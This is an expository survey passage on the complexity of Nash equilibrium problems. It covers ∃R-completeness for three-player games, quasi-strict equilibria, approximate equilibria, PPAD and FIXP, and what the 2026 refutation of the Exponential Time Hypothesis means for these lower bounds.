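*The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games* (2019) notes that deciding whether the number of equilibria is odd or even is also hard. The parity argument, which shows that every nondegenerate bimatrix game has an odd number of equilibria, doesn't settle the question because the games built from satisfiable formulas are degenerate. In the example, the mixture of x₁ and ¬x₂ has a support of size two but seven pure best responses.

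If a game has a continuum of equilibria, their number is not finite, and we have to count something else. Four quantities are always finite in a bimatrix game: the pairs of supports that occur in equilibrium, the extreme equilibria, the maximal Nash subsets and the components. They can differ enormously:

| Game | Support pairs | Extreme equilibria | Maximal Nash subsets | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
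| Neither player affects their own payoff (2 × 2) | 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Three-by-two game with a segment | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Kohlberg–Mertens loop | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Both lose 1 if they match, 20 strategies | 3,484,687,251 | 381 | 1,048,575 | 2 |

All four counts have the same difficulty. In the game built from a formula, every equilibrium is isolated and has its own pair of supports, so each count equals the number of satisfying assignments plus 1. Conitzer and Sandholm point this out for components. With three or more players, the set of equilibria may be curved, but the numbers of support combinations and components are still finite.

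### Three players and the existential theory of the reals

With three or more players, an equilibrium's supports no longer serve as a short proof, because checking them means solving polynomial equations. The probabilities may also be irrational or exponentially long to write down.

This has led to a mistake in the literature. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group of players can change their strategies together so that every member gains. Nicola Gatti, Marco Rocco and Tuomas Sandholm showed that a computer can check in polynomial time whether a given profile with rational probabilities is a strong equilibrium, and concluded that deciding whether a game has a strong equilibrium is NP-complete. Berthelsen and Hansen (2020), in *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria*, point out that a game may have strong equilibria but none with rational probabilities,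 or only rational ones too long to write down.

These questions fit the class ∃R, the existential theory of the reals. Its basic problem is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. A problem belongs to ∃R if it translates into the basic problem in polynomial time, and it is ∃R-complete if the basic problem also translates into it in polynomial time. Most questions about equilibria belong to ∃R, because we can write down the equilibrium conditions and add the required property as a further equation or inequality.

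∃R contains NP. John Canny proved in 1988 that every problem in ∃R can be solved with polynomial memory, though possibly in exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered this upper bound with a result released in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Hansen and Nie (2026) report in *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* that the new result places ∃R in the counting hierarchy. This class contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it can use answers to counting problems like those in #P, to counting problems that themselves use such answers, and so on for a fixed number of levels.

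The harder direction is to turn equations into a game. Berthelsen and Hansen's method is easy to follow for the equation 2z² = 1. Let x and y be the probabilities with which players 2 and 3 choose the first of their two strategies. We want x = y and 2xy = 1. The table shows the values of x − y and 2xy − 1 for each combination of pure strategies:

| Strategies of players 2 and 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
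|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x − y** | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **2xy − 1** | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Player 1 chooses a row of the table and a sign. With a plus, player 1 receives twice the entry, and players 2 and 3 each pay the entry. With a minus, the payments are reversed. The game is zero-sum, and player 1's expected payoff is twice the value of the chosen expression, with the chosen sign.

If either expression is nonzero, player 1 can earn a positive amount by choosing it with the right sign. So in an equilibrium where every player gets 0, both expressions must be zero, which means x = y = 1/√2. Conversely, if players 2 and 3 use these probabilities and player 1 mixes evenly over all four choices, no player can gain by switching. If the equation were 2z² = 3, which has no solution between 0 and 1, player 1 would get a positive payoff in every equilibrium.

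The general construction allows any number of equations and unknowns. Deciding whether a three-player game has an equilibrium in which every player gets at least 0 is therefore ∃R-complete, even if the game is zero-sum. Berthelsen and Hansen then give each player one more strategy, which has the same role as f. The payoffs are set so that all three players choosing their new strategies is an equilibrium, and the only other equilibria are those of the original game in which every player gets 0. So deciding whether a second equilibrium exists is also ∃R-complete, as is deciding whether some equilibrium has prescribed strategies in its supports.

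Marcus Schaefer and Daniel Štefankovič proved the first result of this kind, about whether a game has an equilibrium in which no strategy has a probability above 1/2. Two other groups extended it to questions about whether a second equilibrium exists and about the supports and payoffs of equilibria. Berthelsen and Hansen showed that most of these questions remain as hard in three-player zero-sum games, although linear programming solves two-player zero-sum games. They also proved that deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is ∃R-complete for three or more players.

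### Is there an irrational equilibrium, or a rational one?

A bimatrix game with rational payoffs has an irrational equilibrium exactly when it has infinitely many equilibria. Isolated equilibria are extreme and therefore rational, so a game with finitely many equilibria has only rational ones. An infinite set of equilibria contains a segment, and every segment contains irrational points.

Berthelsen and Hansen proved that deciding whether a three-player game has an irrational equilibrium is ∃R-hard. They take any system of equations and add z² = 2 for a new unknown z. This doesn't affect whether the system has a real solution, but it makes every solution irrational. In the resulting game, the equilibrium in which everyone chooses the extra strategy is rational, so an irrational equilibrium exists exactly when the original system has a real solution.

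Berthelsen and Hansen did not know whether any algorithm can always answer this question. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of ∃R-complete and related problems, adds that the question is ∃R-hard even if all payoffs are 0 or 1, but gives no upper bound on its difficulty.

The question is decidable, because the methods for describing semialgebraic sets give an algorithm, though a slow one. We can tell from a cell decomposition whether the set of equilibria is finite. If it is infinite, some player's probability for some strategy takes infinitely many values across the equilibria. These values form a semialgebraic subset of the line, so they include an interval and hence an irrational number. If the set of equilibria is finite, we can specify each probability by a polynomial and an interval, then test whether it equals one of the polynomial's finitely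 many rational roots.

To study whether a rational equilibrium exists, Berthelsen and Hansen replace the extra strategy with a small three-player game whose only equilibrium is irrational. In that equilibrium, two of the players choose their first strategy with probability 3 − √6. The combined game has a rational equilibrium only if the system of equations has a rational solution.

A rational solution may be very large, while probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so we write each unknown as v/w, with v between −1 and 1 and w between 0 and 1. To exclude w = 0, we add the equation a² + wb = 2, where a and b are new rational unknowns. If w is positive, we can pick a rational number a just below √2 so that b = (2 − a²)/w is between 0 and 1. If w is 0, then a² would have to be 2, which is impossible for a rational number.

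The 2024 catalogue accordingly lists the question as hard for ∃Q, the counterpart of ∃R for rational solutions, and notes that nobody knew whether it was decidable. The answer depends on a version of a problem that David Hilbert posed in 1900. He asked for an algorithm to decide whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such algorithm exists. The same question about rational solutions stayed open until 2026, when OpenAI proved that it is undecidable too (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026, October results). Sun (2026) then showed in *38 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals* that no algorithm works even for equations in 38 unknowns.

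No algorithm can decide for every three-player game whether it has a rational equilibrium, because equations with rational solutions translate into games with rational equilibria. A computer can test all rational profiles and will eventually find a rational equilibrium if there is one, but if there is none, the search never ends. This problem arises only in the exceptional games with infinitely many equilibria. When there are finitely many, a computer can find them all and check whether any is rational.

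### Quasi-strict equilibria

In an equilibrium, players may leave some of their best responses unused. John Harsanyi introduced quasi-strict equilibria, in which every player uses all of their pure best responses, in 1973. He proved that in almost all games every equilibrium is quasi-strict.

In the game built from the example formula, the default equilibrium is quasi-strict, because f is the only best response to itself. The other two equilibria aren't, since each player uses only two of seven best responses. In the three-by-two game with a segment of equilibria, the points inside the segment are quasi-strict. The endpoints aren't, because the column player leaves column 5 unused at one end and the row player leaves row 2 unused at the other, although both are best responses.

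In 1999 Henk Norde proved that every bimatrix game has a quasi-strict equilibrium. Nash's method doesn't prove this directly because the fixed points of a continuous function form a closed set, while the quasi-strict equilibria in the example above form a segment without its ends, which is not closed. In November 2026 Hansen and Nie found a simpler proof that still uses Brouwer's theorem.

The opponent's best responses divide each player's mixed strategies into regions. Choosing one point inside each region and one inside each of its faces, then joining these points, forms small simplices. The corners of each small simplex come from nested faces. From smaller to larger faces, the support can only grow and the opponent's set of best responses can only shrink.

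Each chosen point has two uniform mixtures, one over its support and one over the opponent's best responses to it. Interpolating between the chosen points extends both mixtures continuously to all strategies. A variant of Nash's map then has a fixed point, a pair of strategies (x, y) where each strategy's support mixture equals the other's best-response mixture.

The fixed point itself need not be an equilibrium, but it leads to a quasi-strict one. Let the first simplex be the smallest of the small simplices that contains x, and the second the smallest that contains y. The row player uses the corner of the first simplex that belongs to the largest face, and the column player uses the corner of the second that belongs to the smallest face. The row player's strategy then has the largest support of any corner of the first simplex, and the column player's strategy has the largest set of best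 responses of any corner of the second. These two sets are equal because they are where the two matching mixtures are positive. The column player's support and the set of best responses to the row player's strategy are the smallest in their simplices, and they are equal because they are where the other two matching mixtures are highest.

Hansen and Nie also used this proof to show that finding a quasi-strict equilibrium of a bimatrix game is PPAD-complete, so in this sense it is no harder than finding any equilibrium at all. Its exact difficulty had been an open problem.

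With three players, a quasi-strict equilibrium may not exist. Cutting one of Hansen and Nie's constructions down to two strategies per player gives this zero-sum example, where the payoffs are in player order:

| Player 1 | Players 2 and 3: in, in | in, out | out, in | out, out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **in** | 1, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 1 |
| **out** | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 0 | 0, −1, 1 |

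Suppose player 2 sometimes chooses "out". Player 3 then does better with "out", and so player 1 does too. But then player 2 loses a payoff of 1 by choosing "out", a contradiction. So player 2 always chooses "in", and player 3 gets 0 from either strategy. If player 3 ever chose "in", player 1 would choose "in" to get a positive payoff, and player 2 would switch to "out" to avoid the loss. Therefore, in every equilibrium, player 3 always chooses "out", even though "in" would give the same payoff.

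The full construction replaces the payoffs in the first cell with a table of polynomials, like the one for 2z² = 1. A quasi-strict equilibrium then exists exactly when players 2 and 3 can make all the polynomials zero. Deciding whether a game with three or more players has a quasi-strict equilibrium is therefore ∃R-complete, even for zero-sum games. Felix Brandt and Felix Fischer had shown in 2008 that the problem is NP-hard.

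## A game with a million strategies and the search for one equilibrium

Suppose two players have a million strategies each and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The payoff table has two trillion entries, and an equilibrium may use every strategy. For example, in a version of matching pennies, each player names a number from 1 to n. The row player gets 1 if the numbers match, and the column player gets 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses every number with probability 1/n.

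Much simpler strategies come close to equilibrium. If both players mix evenly over the same ten numbers, the row player gets 1/10 and can't do better. The column player gets 9/10 and could get 1 by naming any number outside the ten, a gain of 1/10. An ε-equilibrium is a profile in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy, so this profile is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.1.

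### Sampling from an unknown equilibrium

In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta proved that every two-player game with n strategies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1 has an ε-equilibrium in which each player mixes equally over a multiset of about

k = 12 ln n / ε²

strategies. A multiset can contain the same strategy several times, so every probability is a multiple of 1/k. For n = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, k is about 16,600. With a trillion strategies per player it would only double.

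The proof starts from an exact equilibrium (x, y), which exists by Nash's theorem. Draw k rows at random according to x and k columns according to y, all independently. Let x′ mix equally over the drawn rows and y′ over the drawn columns. A given row's expected payoff against y′ is the average of k independent random payoffs, each with expectation equal to the row's payoff against y. Hoeffding's 1963 inequality implies that such an average differs from its expectation by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/2).

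There are n rows and n columns, so the chance that any of their payoffs changes by more than ε/2 is at most 4n · e^(−kε²/2). For k = 12 ln n / ε², this bound equals 4/n⁵, or 4 × 10⁻³⁰ in the example.

Suppose no payoff changes by more than ε/2, and let u be the row player's best payoff against y. Every drawn row belongs to the support of x, so it earns u against y and at least u − ε/2 against y′. No row earns more than u + ε/2 against y′. Every drawn row is therefore within ε of optimal against y′, and the same argument applies to the columns. This makes (x′, y′) a well-supported ε-equilibrium, which is a stronger property than being an ε-equilibrium.

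A much smaller k would also work, because the failure probability drops below 1 as soon as k exceeds 2 ln(4n)/ε². In the example, 3,041 strategies per player are enough.

### Searching through the small mixtures

Because we can't sample from an equilibrium we don't know, we try every pair of multisets of size k. Each player has at most nᵏ of them, so there are at most n²ᵏ pairs, and testing one pair takes polynomial time. The search takes n^O(log n/ε²) steps, where O(…) means at most a constant times the expression in brackets.

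For fixed ε, this running time is quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows only like log n. With a million strategies and k = 16,600, the bound is about 10^199,000 pairs of multisets, compared with about 10^602,000 pairs of supports, so neither search is feasible. With a billion strategies, the bound rises to about 10^448,000 pairs of multisets, and the number of pairs of supports rises to about 10^602,000,000.

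The search also finds ε-equilibria with good payoffs. If we sample from the exact equilibrium with the highest total payoff, each drawn strategy earns within ε/2 of its payoff in that equilibrium. So some pair of multisets is an ε-equilibrium whose total payoff is at most ε below the exact equilibrium's.

A much quicker method works for ε = 1/2. Let i be any row, j a best response to i, and r a best response to j. The column player plays j, and the row player plays i and r with probability 1/2 each. The row player already plays a best response half the time, so switching gains at most 1/2. The column player can gain nothing against row i and at most 1 against row r, so switching gains at most 1/2 on average. Finding j and r requires reading one row of the column player's payoffs and one column of the row player's, which is two million of the game's two trillion payoffs.

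According to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), the best polynomial-time guarantee for two-player games improved from an ε of about 0.3393 in 2008 to 1/3 in 2023 and about 0.30954 in 2026. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for ε = 0.1.

### Nearly optimal play can be far from equilibrium

Finding an equilibrium can mean finding an exact equilibrium, an ε-equilibrium, or a profile in which every probability is within ε of its value in an exact equilibrium. The last two differ even in a game with one player. Suppose the player gets 1 from the first choice and 1 − ε from the second. The only exact equilibrium is to make the first choice with probability 1. Making the second choice with probability 1 is an ε-equilibrium because it gives the player only ε less, but both probabilities are off by 1.

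If a strategy profile is near an exact equilibrium, no player can gain much by switching strategies. Suppose we can turn each player's strategy into their strategy in that equilibrium by moving a total probability of at most δ. In a two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1, the best payoff available to a player is then within δ of its equilibrium value, and the player's actual payoff is within 2δ of its equilibrium value, so neither player can gain more than 3δ.

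With two players, we can turn a good enough approximation into an exact equilibrium. Given a well-supported ε-equilibrium, a linear program finds the smallest error possible for strategies with the same supports or smaller ones. This minimum is a fraction of polynomial bit length, so it is either 0 or at least 2^(−p), where p is polynomial in the size of the game. Since the minimum is at most ε, it must be 0 if ε is below 2^(−p), and the linear program then finds an exact equilibrium.

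With more players, the necessary ε can be extremely small. In the game that squares 1/2 ten times, each member of the last pair chooses action 0 with probability 2⁻¹⁰²⁴. We can add a player whose first action gives a payoff of 1 if a particular member of that pair chooses action 0 and 0 otherwise, and whose second action always gives 0. In the only equilibrium, this player always chooses the first action, but always choosing the second would lower their expected payoff by only 2⁻¹⁰²⁴.

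### Following a path through an exponentially large graph

The Lemke–Howson algorithm follows a directed path to an exact equilibrium. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD for search problems in which the same kind of path argument guarantees that a solution exists.

The basic problem in PPAD is End of the Line. An instance consists of a successor circuit S and a predecessor circuit P, both Boolean and each mapping m-bit strings to m-bit strings. There is an arrow from v to w if S(v) = w and P(w) = v, so every string has at most one arrow in and one out. The all-zero string has an arrow out but none in. The task is to find a string where a path ends, or a string other than all zeros where a path starts.

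For m = 3, the arrows might be 000 → 101 → 011 and 110 → 001, with the other three strings isolated. Then 011, 110 and 001 are solutions. We can check all eight strings, but for m = 100 there are more than 10³⁰, even if the circuits have only a few thousand gates. The circuits quickly give the neighbours of any string, but not the end of its path.

Any of these solutions counts as an answer to the problem, and this affects how hard it is. Goldberg describes results showing that finding the particular equilibria that certain path-following methods reach is PSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory.

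A search problem belongs to PPAD if we can translate it into End of the Line in polynomial time and translate any solution back. It is PPAD-complete if End of the Line also translates into it. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would therefore give us one for every problem in PPAD.

NP-completeness is not the right measure of how hard it is to find one equilibrium, because an equilibrium always exists. Suppose we could turn any logical formula into a bimatrix game so that we could tell from any equilibrium whether the formula was satisfiable. As Goldberg explains, an equilibrium of the game for an unsatisfiable formula would then be a short proof of unsatisfiability, and such proofs probably don't always exist.

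PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. If P equals NP, every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm, but that could be true even if P and NP differ. The main reason to think PPAD-complete problems are hard is that the circuits in End of the Line can be arbitrary, and nobody knows a general way to find the end of a path without following it step by step.

### From paths to games

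Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with three or more players, with ε as part of the input. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) that finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game is also PPAD-complete. They also showed that no algorithm finds ε-equilibria of two-player games in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε, unless every PPAD problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

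One direction uses methods from the existence proofs. For two players, the signs of the Lemke–Howson paths determine which way the arrows point. For more players, the walk through a Sperner subdivision passes through each door with label 0 on the left and label 1 on the right, which determines which way it goes. Applied to Nash's map, this walk leads to an ε-equilibrium.

The other direction has to build a game from arbitrary circuits. It first turns the paths of End of the Line into thin tubes inside a cube and defines a continuous function from the cube to itself. Far from the tubes, the function moves all points in one default direction. Inside them, the movements depend on the course of the path and cancel only near solutions, so an approximate fixed point reveals a solution.

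Next, players compute the function, with their probabilities as the numbers. To add probabilities a and b, for example, take two players who choose their first actions with probabilities c and d. Their gains from the first action are

- first player: a + b − d
- second player: c − a − b.

If c were below both a + b and 1, the second player would choose d = 0, and the first would then want to raise c. If c were above a + b, the second would choose d = 1, and the first would want to lower c. So c equals a + b, or 1 if a + b is greater than 1.

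A player who gains a − b by choosing the first action over the second effectively compares a and b, choosing the first action if a is larger and the second if b is larger. If they are equal, the player may do anything. In an ε-equilibrium, the comparison is unreliable whenever a and b are within ε of each other. The construction therefore evaluates the function at many nearby points and averages the results, because only a few of the points can lie close to a boundary where a comparison fails.

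Chen, Deng and Teng collected such operations in a problem called the generalised circuit. The task is to find numbers between 0 and 1 that approximately satisfy a list of arithmetic, comparison and logical conditions, which may refer to each other in a circle. According to *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026), earlier work showed that the problem is PPAD-hard for every permitted error below 1/10.

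Finally, two players take over the roles of all the others. We divide the small players into two groups so that each player's payoff depends only on the other group. The row player picks one member of the first group and an action for that member, and the column player does the same for the second group. Adding a high-stakes game of generalised matching pennies makes both pick the members of their group almost equally often. The smaller original payoffs then determine how they split each member's probability between that member's actions. If each group has N members with two actions each, the bimatrix game has only 2N strategies per player.

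### FIXP and points near an exact equilibrium

With three or more players, an exact equilibrium may have irrational probabilities, so it can't be the output of a problem in PPAD. Etessami and Yannakakis defined the class FIXP for such problems. An instance describes a function from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself as a list of additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions, maxima and minima, starting from the unknowns and rational constants. The solutions are the fixed points of this function.

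Nash's map uses only these operations, so the problem of finding an exact equilibrium is in FIXP for any number of players. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that it is FIXP-complete for three players.

They also proved that PPAD corresponds to the part of FIXP in which the functions are piecewise linear, as Hansen and Nie recall. On the interval from 0 to 1, the linear function 1 − z/2 has the rational fixed point 2/3, while 1 − z², which multiplies the unknown by itself, has the irrational fixed point (√5 − 1)/2. Similarly, a two-player game with rational payoffs always has a rational equilibrium, but a three-player game with rational payoffs may have only irrational ones.

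The corresponding class for finding a rational point within ε of a fixed point is FIXPₐ.

| What we ask for | Two players | Three or more players |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equilibrium | PPAD-complete | FIXP-complete |
| ε-equilibrium, with ε part of the input | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Point within ε of an exact equilibrium | PPAD-complete | FIXPₐ-complete |

FIXPₐ appears to be harder than PPAD because it includes comparisons between sums of square roots and integers. We can build such a comparison into a game. For a number c between 0 and 1, take four players with these gains from their first actions:

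| Player | Probability of first action | Gain from first action |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | x | 1/2 − z |
| **X′** | x′ | x − w |
| **W** | w | x′ − x |
| **Z** | z | xx′ − c |

X′ and W copy x, as in the copying game, so Z gains x² − c. If x² were above c, Z would choose z = 1, and X would respond with x = 0. If x² were below c, Z would choose z = 0, and X would respond with x = 1. Both cases are contradictory, so x = √c.

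To compare √d₁ + … + √dₙ with an integer k, we divide every root and k by a number large enough to make the roots less than 1, and use four players for each root. One more player, V, gains the sum of the scaled roots minus the scaled k from the first action. In every exact equilibrium, V chooses the first action if the sum is above k and the second if it is below. We can therefore read the answer from any profile within 1/4 of an exact equilibrium. Etessami and Yannakakis do this with only three players, which keeps the payoff table small.

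An ε-equilibrium may not answer it. For example,

√999,999 + √1,000,001 ≈ 1999.99999999975.

This is below 2000, so V must choose the second action in equilibrium. If we divide all payoffs by 2000, choosing the first action instead lowers V's payoff by only about 10⁻¹³.

We don't know how many digits are needed in general. Exact ties are easy to recognise, because a sum of square roots of positive integers is an integer only if all the integers are squares, as *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility* (2026) explains. When there is no tie, the known general bounds allow a difference so small that it shows up only after exponentially many digits. If polynomially many digits were always enough, and we had an explicit bound on that number, a computer could settle every comparison in polynomial time.

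*On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) notes that the comparison is still not known to be in NP. It would be in NP if finding a point near an exact equilibrium belonged to PPAD, because solutions to PPAD problems are short and easy to check. The best upper bounds are much weaker than membership in NP. *∃R ⊆ CH* (2026) shows that a randomised algorithm with access to answers to counting problems like those in #P could make the comparison in polynomial time.

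### What the refuted hypothesis supported

PPAD-completeness doesn't show whether the quasi-polynomial search for ε-equilibria is the best possible. Proving that it is requires an assumption about running times. The usual one was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem with at most three literals per clause, needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables.

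In October 2026 OpenAI refuted ETH with an algorithm whose running time is 2 to the power of a constant times n log log n/√log n. For large n, this exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refuted it. The saving is purely theoretical at present. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

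The PPAD-completeness, NP-hardness and ∃R-completeness results still hold, because they translate one problem into another and assume nothing about how long either takes. P versus NP is also still open. Lance Fortnow adds in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the failure of ETH does not make the lower bounds derived from it false. They are now unproven, but some may still be true.

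One of these bounds is for finding an ε-equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the best possible. Under ETH, this takes quasi-polynomial time, which matches the running time of the search through multisets. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) mentions this bound and a similar one for free games, in which a referee asks two cooperating players independently chosen questions.

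The reduction behind the bound turns a formula of size s into a game with about 2^√s strategies per player, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. A polynomial-time algorithm for the game would therefore solve 3-SAT in roughly 2^(c√s) steps for some constant c, far fewer than the new algorithms need, so a weaker hypothesis could restore most of the bound. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt formulated in 1990. It is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−δ)) steps for any constant δ > 0. This hypothesis is consistent with the new algorithms and still rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for the ε-equilibrium with nearly the best total payoff.

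Some replacements would be too weak. Bill Gasarch suggests in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that one could assume only that 3-SAT has no 2^(n^c) algorithm for some c between 0 and 1. If c is below 1/2, this doesn't rule out an algorithm with exponent √s, so the reduction no longer gives a lower bound.

Other evidence does not depend on ETH. Elad Hazan and Robert Krauthgamer showed that finding an ε-equilibrium with nearly the best total payoff is at least as hard as finding a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network, a problem for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

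### Does Rubinstein's bound still stand?

A lower bound on the time to find any ε-equilibrium, good or bad, needs a different hypothesis. In *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, Rubinstein (2016) assumed a version of ETH for PPAD, which states that End of the Line takes at least 2 to the power s/(log s)ᶜ steps for some constant c, where s is the size of the two circuits. Under this hypothesis, there is a fixed ε > 0 for which finding an ε-equilibrium of an n × n game takes about n^(log n) steps, though the log n in the exponent may be raised to a power slightly below 1. Apart from that gap, the search by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta would be optimal.

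The proof turns circuits of size s into a game with n ≈ 2^√s strategies per player. Since log n is about √s, 2ˢ is about n^(log n). In a game this small, each strategy can encode only about √s bits of a point in the cube. Rubinstein therefore uses error-correcting codes to represent the points, so that a player can compute one part of the function's value from a small part of the input. The codes also keep different points on a path far apart, so the end of a path can be recovered even from an ε-equilibrium with constant ε.

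The refutation of ETH affects the hypothesis for PPAD. We can describe an instance of End of the Line by a 3-SAT formula with roughly one variable per gate, whose satisfying assignments correspond to the solutions. The new algorithm finds a solution by fixing the input bits one at a time. Its running time is 2 to the power of a constant times s log log s/√log s, so a hypothesis that End of the Line requires 2^(cs) steps would now be false.

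Rubinstein's hypothesis still stands because it allows the exponent to be smaller than s by a factor of any fixed power of log s. Deng and colleagues also conclude that the new algorithms do not directly contradict it. The lower bound doesn't need the full hypothesis. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* states that an algorithm that reduced the exponent in n^(log n) by a factor of a constant power of log n would solve End of the Line in 2^(s^(1−δ)) steps for some δ > 0, and nobody has found such an algorithm.

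However, the case for the hypothesis is weaker than it was in 2016. Rubinstein pointed to the wide use of ETH, which no longer counts in its favour. The other argument was that an algorithm needs exponentially many evaluations if it can only evaluate the two circuits without looking inside them. But an algorithm that can only test assignments of a formula also needs exponentially many tests, and there is still a faster algorithm for 3-SAT.

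Two results from 2026 build on the hypothesis for PPAD. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) studies how the running time grows as ε shrinks. It also assumes that approximately satisfying most of the conditions in a generalised circuit is already PPAD-hard, a conjecture that OpenAI has since proved. Its combined assumption allows the same logarithmic factors as Rubinstein's, so the new 3-SAT algorithms do not contradict it either.

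Deng and colleagues show that more players can make even very poor approximations hard to find. For any fixed ε below 1, say 0.99, there is a fixed number of players for which finding an ε-equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time under the hypothesis for PPAD. Every profile is a 1-equilibrium when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so no polynomial-time method would achieve a fixed ε better than this trivial one for every fixed number of players. Their games are symmetric, with all payoffs 0 or 1.
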